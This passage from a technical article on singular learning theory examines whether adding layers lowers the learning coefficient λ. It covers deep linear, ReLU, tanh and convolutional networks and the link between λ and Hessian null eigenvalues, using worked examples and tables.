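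The smallest example has two inputs, two outputs and a true map of zero. With one 2 × 2 matrix, all four entries must be zero, so there are four conditions and λ = 2. With two matrices, the product AB must be zero. *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) lists the three ways this can happen: A is zero, B is zero, or both matrices have rank at most one and A maps every output of B to zero.

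The first two ways still require four conditions each, but the third requires only three. One condition makes the determinant of A zero, another does the same for B, and the last aligns the direction that B produces with the direction that A maps to zero. So λ falls from 2 to 3/2. *Dead Directions* (2026) reaches the same value by a different route and explains why a simpler method gives only an upper bound of 2. That method uses the Newton polyhedron, a geometric summary of the powers of each weight that appear in the loss. It detects optimal sets that arise from setting individual weights to zero, but it misses the rank-one solutions because they mix the weights together.

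The same reasoning covers wider networks. Let every layer have H units and write Δ = H − r for the excess width. The product of the L matrices must have rank r, so between them the matrices have to lose Δ of the H directions. Suppose that matrix i loses e_i directions, with e_1 + … + e_L = Δ. Making an H × H matrix lose e_i directions takes e_i² conditions, and lining up the losses of two matrices i and j takes another e_i·e_j. The total is

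(Δ² + e_1² + … + e_L²)/2.

Another 2rH − r² conditions then select the true map from all the maps of rank r. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that the optimal set's codimension corresponds to the way of dividing the rank losses among the matrices that requires the fewest conditions. Since the number of conditions for each matrix grows with the square of its loss, this means spreading the losses as evenly as possible.

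Depth lowers λ because it gives the network more places to discard the directions that the true map does not use. In a network of width 100 with a true map of rank 10, Δ is 90. A single matrix has to discard all 90 directions, which takes 8,100 conditions. Two matrices can discard 45 each, which takes 2,025 conditions per matrix and another 2,025 to align them, or 6,075 in total. Three matrices can discard 30 each, for a total of 5,400. Adding the 1,900 conditions that select the true map and halving gives λ = 5,000 for one matrix, 3,987.5 for two and 3,650 for three.

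### Local values can stay high

Depth lowers the local learning coefficient at a weight setting only if at least two of the matrices lose directions. Suppose the two-matrix network represents the true map with one invertible matrix and one that loses all 90 directions. Each choice of the invertible matrix then determines all 10,000 entries of the other, so the local learning coefficient is 5,000, the same as for a network with a single matrix. This holds at any depth if all the matrices but one are invertible.

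Aoyagi's value would describe a trained network only if training ended in the most favourable region. Lau and colleagues did not expect local values in deep linear networks to differ much between global minima, though they were not certain. In the example, the local values at two settings that compute the same function differ by about 1,000. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) generate weight settings with different local learning coefficients within one deep linear network, and test whether numerical estimates of λ reproduce those coefficients. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect that the local value is always half the local codimension, but left the proof to later work.

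### Networks of equal width

Dividing Δ as evenly as possible among L matrices turns the general formula into

λ = (2rH − r²)/2 + (L + 1)Δ²/(4L) + a(L − a)/(4L),

where a is now the remainder when L divides Δ, or L if there is none. Once L reaches Δ, no matrix needs to lose more than one direction, and further matrices cannot make the division any finer. From then on λ is constant at

(2rH − r²)/2 + Δ(Δ + 1)/4.

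For width 100 and rank 10, the formula gives the following values.

| Weight matrices (L) | d/2 | λ | λ as a share of d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 3,650 | 24% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 3,177.5 | 6.4% |
| 90 | 450,000 | 2,997.5 | 0.7% |

Both the ratio claim and the absolute claim hold for this network, but the ratio falls by a factor of 150 while λ falls by 40%. Half of the fall in λ comes from adding the second matrix, and 91% of the fall has occurred by the tenth. Beyond 90 matrices, the ratio keeps falling only because the network gains weights that have no effect on λ.

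To leading order, a Bayesian learner with 90 matrices therefore has 40% less expected test error than one with a single matrix. Narrowing the network would reduce the error more. A two-matrix network with a hidden layer of ten units has 2,000 weights and a λ of 950.

The multiplicity continues to rise after λ has stopped falling, and reaches 901 at L = 100. With a million examples, the λ log n term of the free energy is then about 41,400, and the multiplicity term subtracts about 2,400. Making a very deep linear network deeper can therefore lower its free energy slightly further, but does not lower the leading term of its test error.

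How far λ can fall depends on the rank of the true map. At width 100, the formula gives these limits:

| Rank of true map | λ with one matrix | Lowest λ at any depth | Matrices needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 2,525 | 100 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2,997.5 | 90 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 4,387.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 5,000 | 4,977.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

When the true map has full rank, λ stays at 5,000 at every depth, matching the symmetry count for full-rank linear networks. Even at rank 90, unlimited depth lowers λ by less than half a percent. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi work out the rank-zero case and comment that the codimension depends mainly on the network's width and only weakly on its depth.

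These values also hold only if the true map has exactly the stated rank. Suppose that it acts strongly in ten directions and very weakly, with strength 0.001, in the other 90. Its rank is then 100, and λ is 5,000 at every depth. With inputs and noise of unit variance, however, the weak directions become detectable only at around a million examples, and with much less data the network behaves as if the rank were 10. The benefit of depth would then disappear once the dataset was large enough, though datasets in practice may never reach that size.

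### Inserting a layer

Adding a linear layer to a network never raises λ if the new layer is wide enough. If W is a matrix in the network with H inputs, inserting a layer of K units replaces W with a product VU. When K is at least H, U can preserve all H inputs, for example by copying them to H of the new units. For any such U, V can be chosen to make VU equal any matrix that W could have been. The new weights therefore add free directions without adding conditions.

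Around such settings, the loss therefore has the same exponent as in the original network, so the deeper network's global λ cannot be larger. The same argument with inputs and outputs swapped works if K is at least the number of outputs of W, so the new layer only has to be at least as wide as one of its two neighbours.

Under the selection rule, a new layer lowers λ only if its excess width is less than S/ℓ, and otherwise leaves λ unchanged. In the earlier two-matrix network, with three layers of 100 units and a true map of rank 10, all the excess widths are 90, so S is 270, ℓ is 2 and the limit is 135. Adding a layer of 100 units lowers λ from 3,987.5 to 3,650. Adding a layer of 120 units instead lowers it only to 3,883.5, and a layer of 145 units or more does not change it.

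Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved that reordering the widths does not change the codimension of the set of matrices whose product is zero, a result they found surprising. For example, a network with widths 2, 2 and 3 has ten weights and one with widths 2, 3 and 2 has twelve, but λ is 2 for both when the true map is zero.

The narrowest layer sets a limit on what depth can achieve. If Δ now stands for the excess width of that layer, the matrices together must lose at least Δ directions, and λ can never be less than

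(r·(input width + output width) − r²)/2 + Δ(Δ + 1)/4.

No number of additional layers can take λ below this value unless one of them is narrower than all the existing ones.

This matters for networks whose input and output widths differ greatly. A classifier for small images might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and ten outputs, one for each class. If the true map has rank 5, λ is 3,920 for a single matrix. Adding a hidden layer of 784 units lowers it only to 3,917. A hidden layer of 100 units instead lowers it to 2,210, mostly because the layer is much narrower than the input. A second hidden layer of 100 units lowers λ to 2,207, and adding more of them never takes it below 2,205. The extra layers have little effect because the output layer has only five more units than the true map needs.

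In the paper's conclusion, Aoyagi writes that λ decreases as the number of layers increases, and gives this as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective. The formula supports a weaker claim, that adding a sufficiently wide layer never raises λ. Whether and how much it lowers λ depends on the other widths and on the true map.

### Depth at a fixed number of weights

To test the fixed-budget claim, suppose the input and output widths are 100, the true map has rank 10, and each network has about 20,000 weights. A network with one hidden layer can then have 100 hidden units, and a network with two hidden layers can have 73 units in each. The formula gives λ = 3,987.5 with one hidden layer and λ = 2,718.5 with two.

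The deeper network has the lower λ, as the claim predicts, but its hidden layers are also narrower, with 73 units instead of 100. A network with a single hidden layer of 73 units, whose λ is 3,289, separates the effects of width and depth. Narrowing the hidden layer lowers λ by 698.5, and adding the second hidden layer lowers it by another 570.5, for a total of 1,269. The split depends on the order of the steps. Adding a second layer of 100 units first lowers λ by only 337.5, and narrowing both layers to 73 units then lowers it by 931.5. Narrowing contributes more than depth in either order.

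| Hidden layers | Weights | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 units | 20,000 | 3,987.5 |
| One of 73 units | 14,600 | 3,289 |
| Two of 100 units | 30,000 | 3,650 |
| Two of 73 units | 19,929 | 2,718.5 |
| One of 39 units | 7,800 | 2,150 |
| Two of 39 units | 9,321 | 1,370.5 |
| Nine of 39 units | 19,968 | 1,187 |
| One of 10 units and one of 173 | 20,030 | 950 |

With nine hidden layers, the same budget allows 39 units in each, and λ falls to 1,187. Two hidden layers of 39 units already bring λ down to 1,370.5 with less than half the weights. The other seven layers add more than 10,000 weights and lower λ by a further 183.5.

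The network in the last row of the table shows that the fixed-budget claim does not hold in general. It has only two hidden layers, but one of them has exactly the ten units that the true map needs. Its λ is lower than that of the network with nine hidden layers, which has almost the same number of weights. In linear networks, the claim is a reasonable guide when all the hidden layers have the same width, because depth then forces every layer to be narrow. It fails when a shallow network can have a single narrow layer.

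Narrowing the hidden layers also restricts which maps the network can compute, which these numbers don't reflect. If the true map had rank 50, the network with hidden layers of 39 units could not compute it. Its loss would stay above the minimum that a wider network can reach, and with enough data this excess loss would outweigh any reduction in λ. For a full-rank true map, every hidden layer needs at least 100 units, so a network limited to 20,000 weights can have no more than one hidden layer.

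### The published plot of λ against depth

The most direct published illustration of the conjecture is a plot by Lau and colleagues, who used Aoyagi's formula to calculate λ exactly for random deep linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. (They include the output layer in this count, so it equals the number of weight matrices.) In the plot, λ falls with depth even though the number of weights rises. A second panel shows the multiplicities, many of which are above 1. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the networks are singular, since a regular model always has a multiplicity of 1.

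However, Lau and colleagues drew the width of every layer at random between 100 and 2,000, then the rank of the true map at random between zero and the smallest of these widths. A deeper network is therefore more likely to include a very narrow layer. The smallest width averages about 575 in a network with two matrices, which has three widths, and about 102 in one with 800 matrices, which has 801. The average rank of the true map therefore falls from about 288 to about 51.

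This alone would make λ fall steeply. The first term of Aoyagi's formula depends only on the rank and the input and output widths, not on depth. Under this sampling scheme it averages about 269,000 for networks with two matrices and about 52,000 for networks with 800, a fall of roughly four fifths. The deeper networks in the plot have simpler functions to learn and narrower bottlenecks. The plot therefore doesn't test the absolute claim, which requires a fixed true function. It doesn't test the fixed-budget claim either, because the deeper networks have far more weights.

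## Bounds and counterexamples for nonlinear networks

Nobody has found a counterpart to Aoyagi's formula for deep networks with activation functions. Upper bounds on λ exist for several kinds of network, and they support the ratio claim. Whether the absolute claim holds depends on the activation function as well as the true function. Adding a wide enough ReLU layer never raises λ and sometimes lowers it greatly, but adding a tanh layer can raise it.

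### Why there is no general formula

Hironaka's theorem guarantees coordinates from which λ can be read off, and an algorithm can find them by recursively reducing a problem in m dimensions to problems in fewer dimensions. *Effective Hironaka resolution and its Complexity* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2012) bounds the algorithm's running time by counting how many recursions are nested inside one another. Two nested recursions cover every polynomial running time, and three cover exponential ones. Resolving singularities takes at most m + 3.

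In a network, m is the number of weights, so the guarantee is useless for all but very small networks. Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues (2025) later found in *Effective resolution of singularities* that the dimension contributes far more to such bounds than the degree of the polynomials. These are worst-case guarantees, and special structure can make the problem tractable, as it does for deep linear networks.

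Aoyagi lists further obstacles. The optimal weight settings of a network form continuous sets instead of isolated points, and methods based on Newton polyhedra often fail. Algebraic geometers have mostly studied these exponents over the complex numbers, where their values can differ from those over the real numbers. Kurumadani wrote in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) that a broadly applicable method of calculation "remains elusive". In July 2026, Watanabe still described the dependence of λ on network size as unknown.

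Watanabe's standard theorems do not apply to ReLU networks. They require the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, but the ReLU has a corner at zero. One can still bound the free energy without first proving that it follows the usual law.

### A bound for deep ReLU networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, assume that a smaller ReLU network computes the true function. The learner has at least as many layers, and each of its layers is at least as wide as the corresponding layer of the small network. Any surplus layers must be at least as wide as the small network's last hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, the expected free energy is at most

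nS + (d*/2) log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the noise, d* is the number of weights and biases in the small network, and C does not depend on n.

The proof finds a region of weight settings where the surplus parts do nothing. It divides the learner's parameters into three groups:

- The weights that reproduce the small network stay within about 1/√n of their correct values.
- Negative incoming weights and biases keep the spare neurons inactive, which leaves their outgoing weights free.
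- The surplus layers act as invertible linear maps, like the spare ReLU layers described earlier, and the output layer undoes their combined effect.

Only the weights in the first group need greater precision as n grows. There are d* of them, so the region's volume shrinks like n^(−d*/2). The loss is at most a constant divided by n everywhere in the region, and the bound follows.

Suppose the true function needs 100 non-negative inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs. The small network has 1,120 parameters, so the bound on λ is 560. For learners with hidden layers of 100 neurons, this gives:

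| Weight matrices (L) | d/2 | Upper bound on λ | Bound as a share of d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,555 | 560 | 10% |
| 10 | 45,955 | 560 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 500,455 | 560 | 0.1% |

The ratio claim therefore holds over any long enough series of added layers, but a fixed upper bound on λ does not establish the absolute claim. The bound of 560 can also be lowered to 555, because rescaling the ten working neurons leaves ten directions free within the first group.

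If the inputs are unbounded and take both signs, a spare neuron in the first hidden layer cannot be off for every input, so Nagayasu and Watanabe have to keep its outgoing weights close to zero. This raises the bound in the example from 560 to 1,010. The higher bound depends on the width of the learner's first hidden layer, but it still does not depend on the number of layers.

The free energy minus nS equals the sum of the expected test errors of the Bayesian prediction as the dataset grows from nothing to n examples. The theorem therefore bounds this sum even though the ReLU is not analytic. It bounds the error at a given n only if that error settles into the form λ/n, which Nagayasu and Watanabe state as a condition.

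The constant C can also be large. With ten matrices, the proof uses a region where 81,810 weights and biases of spare neurons are negative. Under a prior symmetric around zero, this alone adds about 56,700 to C, whereas 560·log n is about 7,700 for a million examples. A larger region would give a smaller constant, so the true free energy may be much lower. But the bound on λ does not show that the extra layers are harmless at realistic dataset sizes.

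Real data seldom come from a function that the network can compute exactly. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that the same inequality holds if some small network approximates the true function with a divergence negligible compared with 1/n. As n grows, this may require larger approximating networks, and d* then grows too.

### ReLU layers that lower λ

The insertion argument for linear layers also applies to a new ReLU layer that follows an existing hidden layer and is at least as wide, because such a layer is exactly linear for an open set of positive weights. The deeper network therefore has at least as large a volume of good settings as the shallower one, up to a constant factor. Its λ therefore cannot exceed the shallower network's λ, which is a bound in addition to the fixed ceiling.

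Depth can also fail to lower λ. With non-negative inputs and a true function y = x, the one-weight network y = cx has λ = 1/2. Scaling the output weights of any deeper network scales the whole function, so the loss curves in at least one direction at every perfect fit. This keeps λ at 1/2 or above at any depth.

For other true functions the fall is large, because a deeper network can contain a much smaller representation of the same function. A standard example starts with the tent function on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two ReLU neurons compute it:

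t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Applying the tent map ten times in a row gives a sawtooth with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with ten hidden layers of two neurons computes this sawtooth with 61 parameters. A network with one hidden layer needs over a thousand neurons, because each neuron adds at most one kink and the sawtooth has 1,023.

In a learner with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the data determine the position and size of every kink, together with a slope and an intercept. That makes 2,048 independent quantities, and the loss is quadratic in each to leading order, so λ is 1,024. In a learner with ten hidden layers of the same width, λ is at most 30.5 by the bound of Nagayasu and Watanabe, although this learner has about 9.4 million parameters and the first has 3,073.

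The absolute claim holds here by a factor of more than 30. Added layers reduce λ because they allow a shorter description of this particular function, which is a different reason from the one in the original conjecture. Redundancy only keeps the unused weights from cancelling the gain. If the true function is already simplest with one hidden layer, adding more layers doesn't shorten its description.

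### Convolutional networks and skip connections

Convolutional networks, used mainly for images, apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the input. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called filters. *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) considers networks with 3 × 3 grids and fully connected layers after the convolutional ones. The learner again contains a smaller network that computes the true function.

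Without skip connections, their bound on λ is no longer independent of depth. It is half the parameter count of the small network, plus

H*(9H* + 1)/2

for every surplus convolutional layer, where H* is the number of filters in the small network's last convolutional layer. A later convolution cannot in general undo an earlier one. The proof therefore keeps each surplus layer close to the convolution that copies its input, and all the weights involved in the copying need increasing precision.

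With H* = 64, each surplus layer adds 18,464 to the bound. This is a quarter of what the layer adds to d/2 if the learner's layers have 128 filters. If they have 64, the layer adds the same amount to both, so the bound gives no evidence that λ grows more slowly than d/2.

With skip connections, the bound is again half the small network's parameter count. As in the residual networks described earlier, negative weights are enough to make a surplus layer harmless, so only the signs of its weights matter.

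Nagayasu and Watanabe conclude that the free energy depends on the number of surplus layers in networks without skip connections but not in networks with them. Their theorems prove this only for the upper bounds, and no lower bound shows that λ itself rises with the number of surplus layers. The bound without skip connections is too high, because the central weights of each grid form an ordinary matrix acting on the filters' outputs, and a later layer can undo that matrix. This frees at least H*² weights in each surplus layer.

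Nagayasu and Watanabe also ran a small experiment on artificial 4 × 4 images with two classes. The true function came from a trained network with two filters, and the learners had four filters per layer and up to two surplus convolutional layers. They approximated the Bayesian average with 1,000 samples from Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, and repeated each run ten times. If the error has the form λ/n, multiplying it by n gives an estimate of λ.

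| Surplus convolutional layers | Skip connections | n × test error (standard error) | Upper bound on λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| 1 | No | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| 2 | No | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| 1 | Yes | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| 2 | Yes | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All five estimates are below d/2, well below it for the deeper networks and somewhat below it for the shallowest, in line with the ratio claim. As layers are added, the error hardly changes in networks with skip connections, but in those without them it first falls and then rises almost sixfold. Three of the estimates exceed the theoretical maximum, two by more than two standard errors. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the departures from theory to sampling, which converges slowly in models with many parameters. The experiment is too small and noisy to show how λ itself changes with depth.

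### Training the input weights of a tanh network

In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, Watanabe compares two ways of training a network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. One trains only the output weights and leaves the input weights at random values, while the other trains both. The activation is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The true function is zero, so the training outputs are only noise.

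With fixed input weights the model is regular. It has HN trainable weights, and its expected test error is HN/(2n) to leading order. For the fully trained network, Watanabe gives an upper bound of

α(M)·H^(M/(M+1))·N^(1/(M+1))/n, where α(M) = (M/2)·(2/(M − 1)!)^(1/(M+1)).

The exact value of λ is known for networks with one input and one output, and it confirms that training both layers lowers λ. With 10,000 hidden units, λ is 5,000 when the input weights are fixed and 50 when they are trained, even though training them doubles the number of parameters.

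The reason is that small input weights make the hidden units resemble one another. If every input weight has size n^(−t), the term of degree k in a unit's power series is smaller by a factor of n^(−kt). The high powers are then too small to detect with n examples, so only the coefficients of the low powers have to cancel. At the best value, t = 1/400, shrinking the 10,000 input weights and cancelling the 100 remaining odd powers add 25 each to λ. But even with a million examples, n^(−1/400) is 0.97, so realistic datasets are far too small to approach the limit that defines λ.

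For M = N = 100 and H = 10,000, Watanabe reports test errors of about 500,000/n with fixed input weights and at most about 13,737/n with trained ones. The second figure comes from a formula that is valid only when H is extremely large compared with M, because its derivation assumes that the hidden units outnumber the terms of many successive degrees in the power series. With 100 inputs there are already 171,700 terms of degree three, so 10,000 hidden units are too few.

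Watanabe derives the formula from a more general bound, which can be evaluated directly at these sizes. The bound is tightest at t = 1/6, where the cubic terms just reach the limit of detection. Shrinking the million input weights contributes 1,000,000/6, or about 166,667. The 10,000 linear coefficients, one for each pair of input and output, contribute 1/3 each, or about 3,333 in total. The bound on λ is therefore 170,000, or 17% of d/2. Training the input weights still reduces the guaranteed error to about a third of 500,000/n, but this calculation does not support the reported 36-fold reduction.

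Watanabe also proves that, for any true function and any dataset size n, the expected free energy when both layers learn is never higher than the average over learners with random fixed input weights. The corresponding inequality for test error also requires that the gap in free energy does not shrink as n grows. With a single output and many inputs, the upper bound for the trained network is no better than the value for the network with fixed input weights.

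These comparisons vary which layers are trained but keep the number of layers fixed, so they do not test any of the three claims about depth. Watanabe remarks that "the same conclusion holds even when the number of layers is increased", but gives no proof for that case. A zero true function also makes every hidden unit redundant, which is the situation most favourable to a singular model.

### Other results for one hidden layer

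*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends such bounds to many smooth activation functions and to true functions that use only some of the hidden units. ("Three-layer" counts layers of units, so these networks have two weight matrices.) The bound applies to settings where the spare units have zero incoming and outgoing weights. Kurumadani explains it as a shopping problem in which the budget is the number of spare input weights, the items are terms in the power series, and each item's price is its degree. Buying the cheapest items first, up to a limit set by the number of spare output weights, gives a total equal to twice the spare units' contribution to the bound.

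For the tanh network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the total size of the items is limited to a million. This allows 10,000 items of size 1 and 330,000 of size 3, since tanh has only odd powers. The bound is half the number of items, or 170,000, the same as before. Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU, also has a quadratic term, so the remaining 990,000 allows 495,000 items of size 2, and the bound rises to 252,500. So two networks of the same shape can have quite different bounds because of the activation alone.

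With one input, Kurumadani's bounds match the exact values known for tanh, but with more inputs they can be too high. For example, when the network has a linear activation and d units in each of its three layers, and the true function is zero, the bound is d²/2, while the exact λ is 3d²/8 for even d. A single d × d matrix also has λ = d²/2, so in this example the bound reflects none of the reduction from adding a second matrix. Kurumadani leaves deeper networks to future work.

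Aoyagi gives an exact value of λ for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The method groups the hidden neurons by the inputs on which they are active, removes those that are never active, and adds up the λ of a small linear network for each group. In a network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons with biases, and ten outputs, λ is 100 if the true function uses every neuron and each forms its own group. Each neuron then contributes 10, which matches subtracting one free rescaling direction from its 21 parameters and halving the result. If all ten neurons are active together and compute a map of rank 3, including the bias column, λ is 47.

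Aoyagi's conclusion that λ falls with depth depends on the formula for linear networks, because the ReLU theorem covers only one hidden layer. If a similar sum held for deeper ReLU networks, the reduction seen in linear networks would appear only in groups of neurons that act together and compute a map of lower rank than their width allows.

### A tanh layer that raises λ

None of these papers gives an example in which an added layer raises λ, but three weights are enough to construct one. Start with the network y = cx and the true function y = x, so that λ = 1/2. Then add a residual layer, which keeps its input and adds a tanh unit's output:

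y = c(x + b·tanh(ax)).

The deeper network still computes the true function exactly, for example when c = 1 and b = 0. Since tanh(ax) = ax − a³x³/3 + …, the network's output near the optimal settings is

c(1 + ab)x − (cba³/3)x³ + …,

where the remaining terms contain higher powers of a. To match the true function, the coefficient of x must be 1 and the coefficient of x³ must be zero. If the inputs are spread over an interval around zero, errors in the two coefficients cannot cancel each other. Writing u = c(1 + ab) − 1, the loss therefore behaves like

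u² + b²a⁶,

up to constant factors. The optimal settings are those where u = 0 and at least one of a and b is zero.

Near these settings, u can replace c as a coordinate without changing the exponents of any volume. The two terms of the loss then involve separate variables, and Aoyagi proves that λ is additive in that case. The term u² contributes 1/2. By the rule for products of even powers, b²a⁶ contributes the smaller of 1/2 and 1/6. The total is

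λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

The added layer raises λ from 1/2 to 2/3, which raises the leading term of the Bayesian learner's test error from 1/(2n) to 2/(3n). It also raises d/2 from 1/2 to 3/2, so the ratio of λ to d/2 falls from 100% to 44%. The claim that depth reduces λ relative to d/2 therefore holds for this network, but the claim that depth reduces λ itself is false.

The increase comes from the curvature of tanh. If the added unit were linear, the output would be c(1 + ab)x, only u would matter, and λ would remain 1/2. A ReLU unit would not raise λ either if the inputs were non-negative, since any negative a makes its output zero and leaves b free. A tanh unit has no such range of a, so either b must be close to zero or a must be small enough to make the cubic term undetectable, and both conditions become stricter as the data increase.

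At optimal settings where a = 0, the local learning coefficient is 2/3. Where b = 0 and a is not zero, the loss behaves like u² + b², so the local value is 1, twice that of the original network. The global value is the smaller of the two, 2/3.

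## What null eigenvalues of the Hessian show

Nobody can calculate λ for a realistic nonlinear network, but the number of zero, or null, eigenvalues of the Hessian gives a lower limit for λ and a much looser upper one. Trained networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero, and in linear networks the null share grows with depth. But the count does not determine λ. In some deep linear networks, λ falls as layers are added while the number of non-zero eigenvalues stays the same.

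### Flat directions and redundant directions

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a network with d weights, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, each a direction in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative, so the rank k is the number of positive eigenvalues and the other d − k are null. A direction is flat if its eigenvalue is zero, and redundant if the weights can follow some path that starts in that direction without changing the function the network computes.

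At a minimum of the loss, every redundant direction is flat. The loss is constant along the path where the parameters move in such a direction, so its second derivative along the path is zero. If the path bends, the bend adds a term proportional to the gradient, but the gradient is zero at a minimum. Elsewhere this term can be nonzero, so a redundant direction may have curvature, as Kühn and Rosenow (2026) note in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*.

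The two-weight network f(x) = abx matches the true function 6x wherever ab = 6. For inputs of unit variance, the Hessian at (a, b) = (2, 3) has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), and its eigenvalues are 13 and 0. The null eigenvector is (2, −3), which is tangent to the curve ab = 6 at that point.

A direction can have a null eigenvalue and still affect the loss. The loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but any change in w from there raises it. (A network that computes w²x has this loss, up to a constant factor, when the true function is zero.) This direction adds 1/4 to λ, whereas a curved direction adds 1/2 and a redundant one adds nothing. For losses that are sums of even powers of separate coordinates, *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives the rule that a coordinate entering as s^(2a) adds 1/(2a) to λ. The Hessian has the same null eigenvalue for w⁴, for w⁶ and for a weight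 that has no effect.

Even a Hessian with no positive eigenvalues is compatible with a sizeable λ. In a linear network with more than one hidden layer, the whole Hessian is zero when all the weights are zero, as *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) shows. That point is usually a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions, but it is a global minimum if the true function is zero. With ten 100 × 100 matrices, all 100,000 eigenvalues are then null, while Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 2,750. (The local value at the origin equals the global one here, because shrinking the weights of any other solution brings it as close to the origin as one likes.)

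### The early measurements

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) drew attention to null eigenvalues in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, where they calculated the exact Hessians of small networks. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. After training, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and adding hidden units concentrated them there more tightly. They also trained networks with two hidden layers on a simpler task, separating two clusters of points in the plane. As these networks grew from 18 to 434 parameters, all but two eigenvalues gathered around zero.

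Sagun and colleagues varied the width, the data and the random starting weights, but not the number of layers within either task. Their results therefore concern the size of a network and not its depth.

Some of the small eigenvalues may also be unrelated to redundancy in the model. The learning coefficient depends on the expected loss, but these Hessians came from the training loss. Each of the 1,000 images can constrain at most nine combinations of weights, because the ten class probabilities add up to one. For a network with 100 hidden units, this means that at most 9,000 of the 79,510 eigenvalues can be sizeable near a good fit. Training on class labels also shrinks the curvature, because once a network assigns a probability near one to the correct class, small changes in any weight barely affect the loss. Sagun and colleagues did see the eigenvalues move towards zero during training.

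### Rank formulas for deep linear networks

Depth enters explicitly in Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*. Let q be the smallest width of any layer, including the input and output, and let M be the total number of hidden neurons. Suppose that the inputs vary in every direction and that every weight matrix has full rank, as random starting weights almost always do. The rank of the Hessian of a deep linear network is then

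k = 2qM − Lq² + q·(input width + output width).

Singh and colleagues proved a slightly higher upper bound, and this formula matched the exact rank in their experiments. It includes a part of the Hessian that depends on the network's remaining errors. At a perfect fit that part vanishes, and they proved that what is left has rank

k = q·(input width + output width − q).

The number of layers does not appear in this second formula. For 100 inputs, ten outputs and hidden layers of 100 units, the two formulas give:

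| Weight matrices (L) | Parameters (d) | k at random weights | Share of d | k at a perfect fit | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,900 | 26% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 91,000 | 18,100 | 20% | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 991,000 | 189,100 | 19% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

At random weights, the rank rises with depth, but more slowly than the number of parameters. These weights are not a minimum, so their figures have no direct bearing on λ. At a perfect fit with full-rank matrices, the true map has rank ten and every flat direction is redundant, so λ is 500 at every depth. In this example, depth therefore reduces λ relative to the number of parameters but does not reduce λ itself.

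Singh and colleagues point out that depth, width and bias terms all reduce the Hessian's rank as a share of the parameters, and that all three commonly improve generalisation. The researchers suggest studying the link between the two effects. But the rank itself does not fall in either column of the table as layers are added, and a lower share alone does not reduce the Bayesian test error.

If some of the matrices lose rank, the formulas may overstate the rank of the Hessian, but they remain upper bounds. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf, 2023) derives similar bounds for convolutional networks. At random weights, the Hessian's rank grows in proportion to the number of channels, while the number of parameters grows with the square of that number.

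### What the rank implies for λ

In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (November 2026) proved that k ≤ 2λ at every local minimum of an analytic loss, where λ is the local learning coefficient. They credit an earlier sketch of the idea and use the theorem to bound test error.

The proof rests on the splitting lemma. Near a minimum, one can choose k new coordinates u and d − k new coordinates v in which the loss above its minimum is

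|u|² + R(v),

where R is never negative and has no second-order terms. A smooth change of coordinates does not alter λ. Deleting R(v) can only lower the loss, which enlarges the set of good weights and so cannot raise the exponent. What remains is a sum of k squares, whose exponent is k/2. Therefore λ is at least k/2.

An upper limit follows from the same coordinates. R has no third-order terms either, because a cubic term changes sign and would take R below zero. Close to the minimum, R(v) is therefore at most a constant times |v|⁴. If it were equal to that, each flat direction would add 1/4 to λ. Since R may be smaller, the set of good weights may be larger, and

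k/2 ≤ λ ≤ k/2 + (d − k)/4.

The upper limit is a case of a more general result by Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*.

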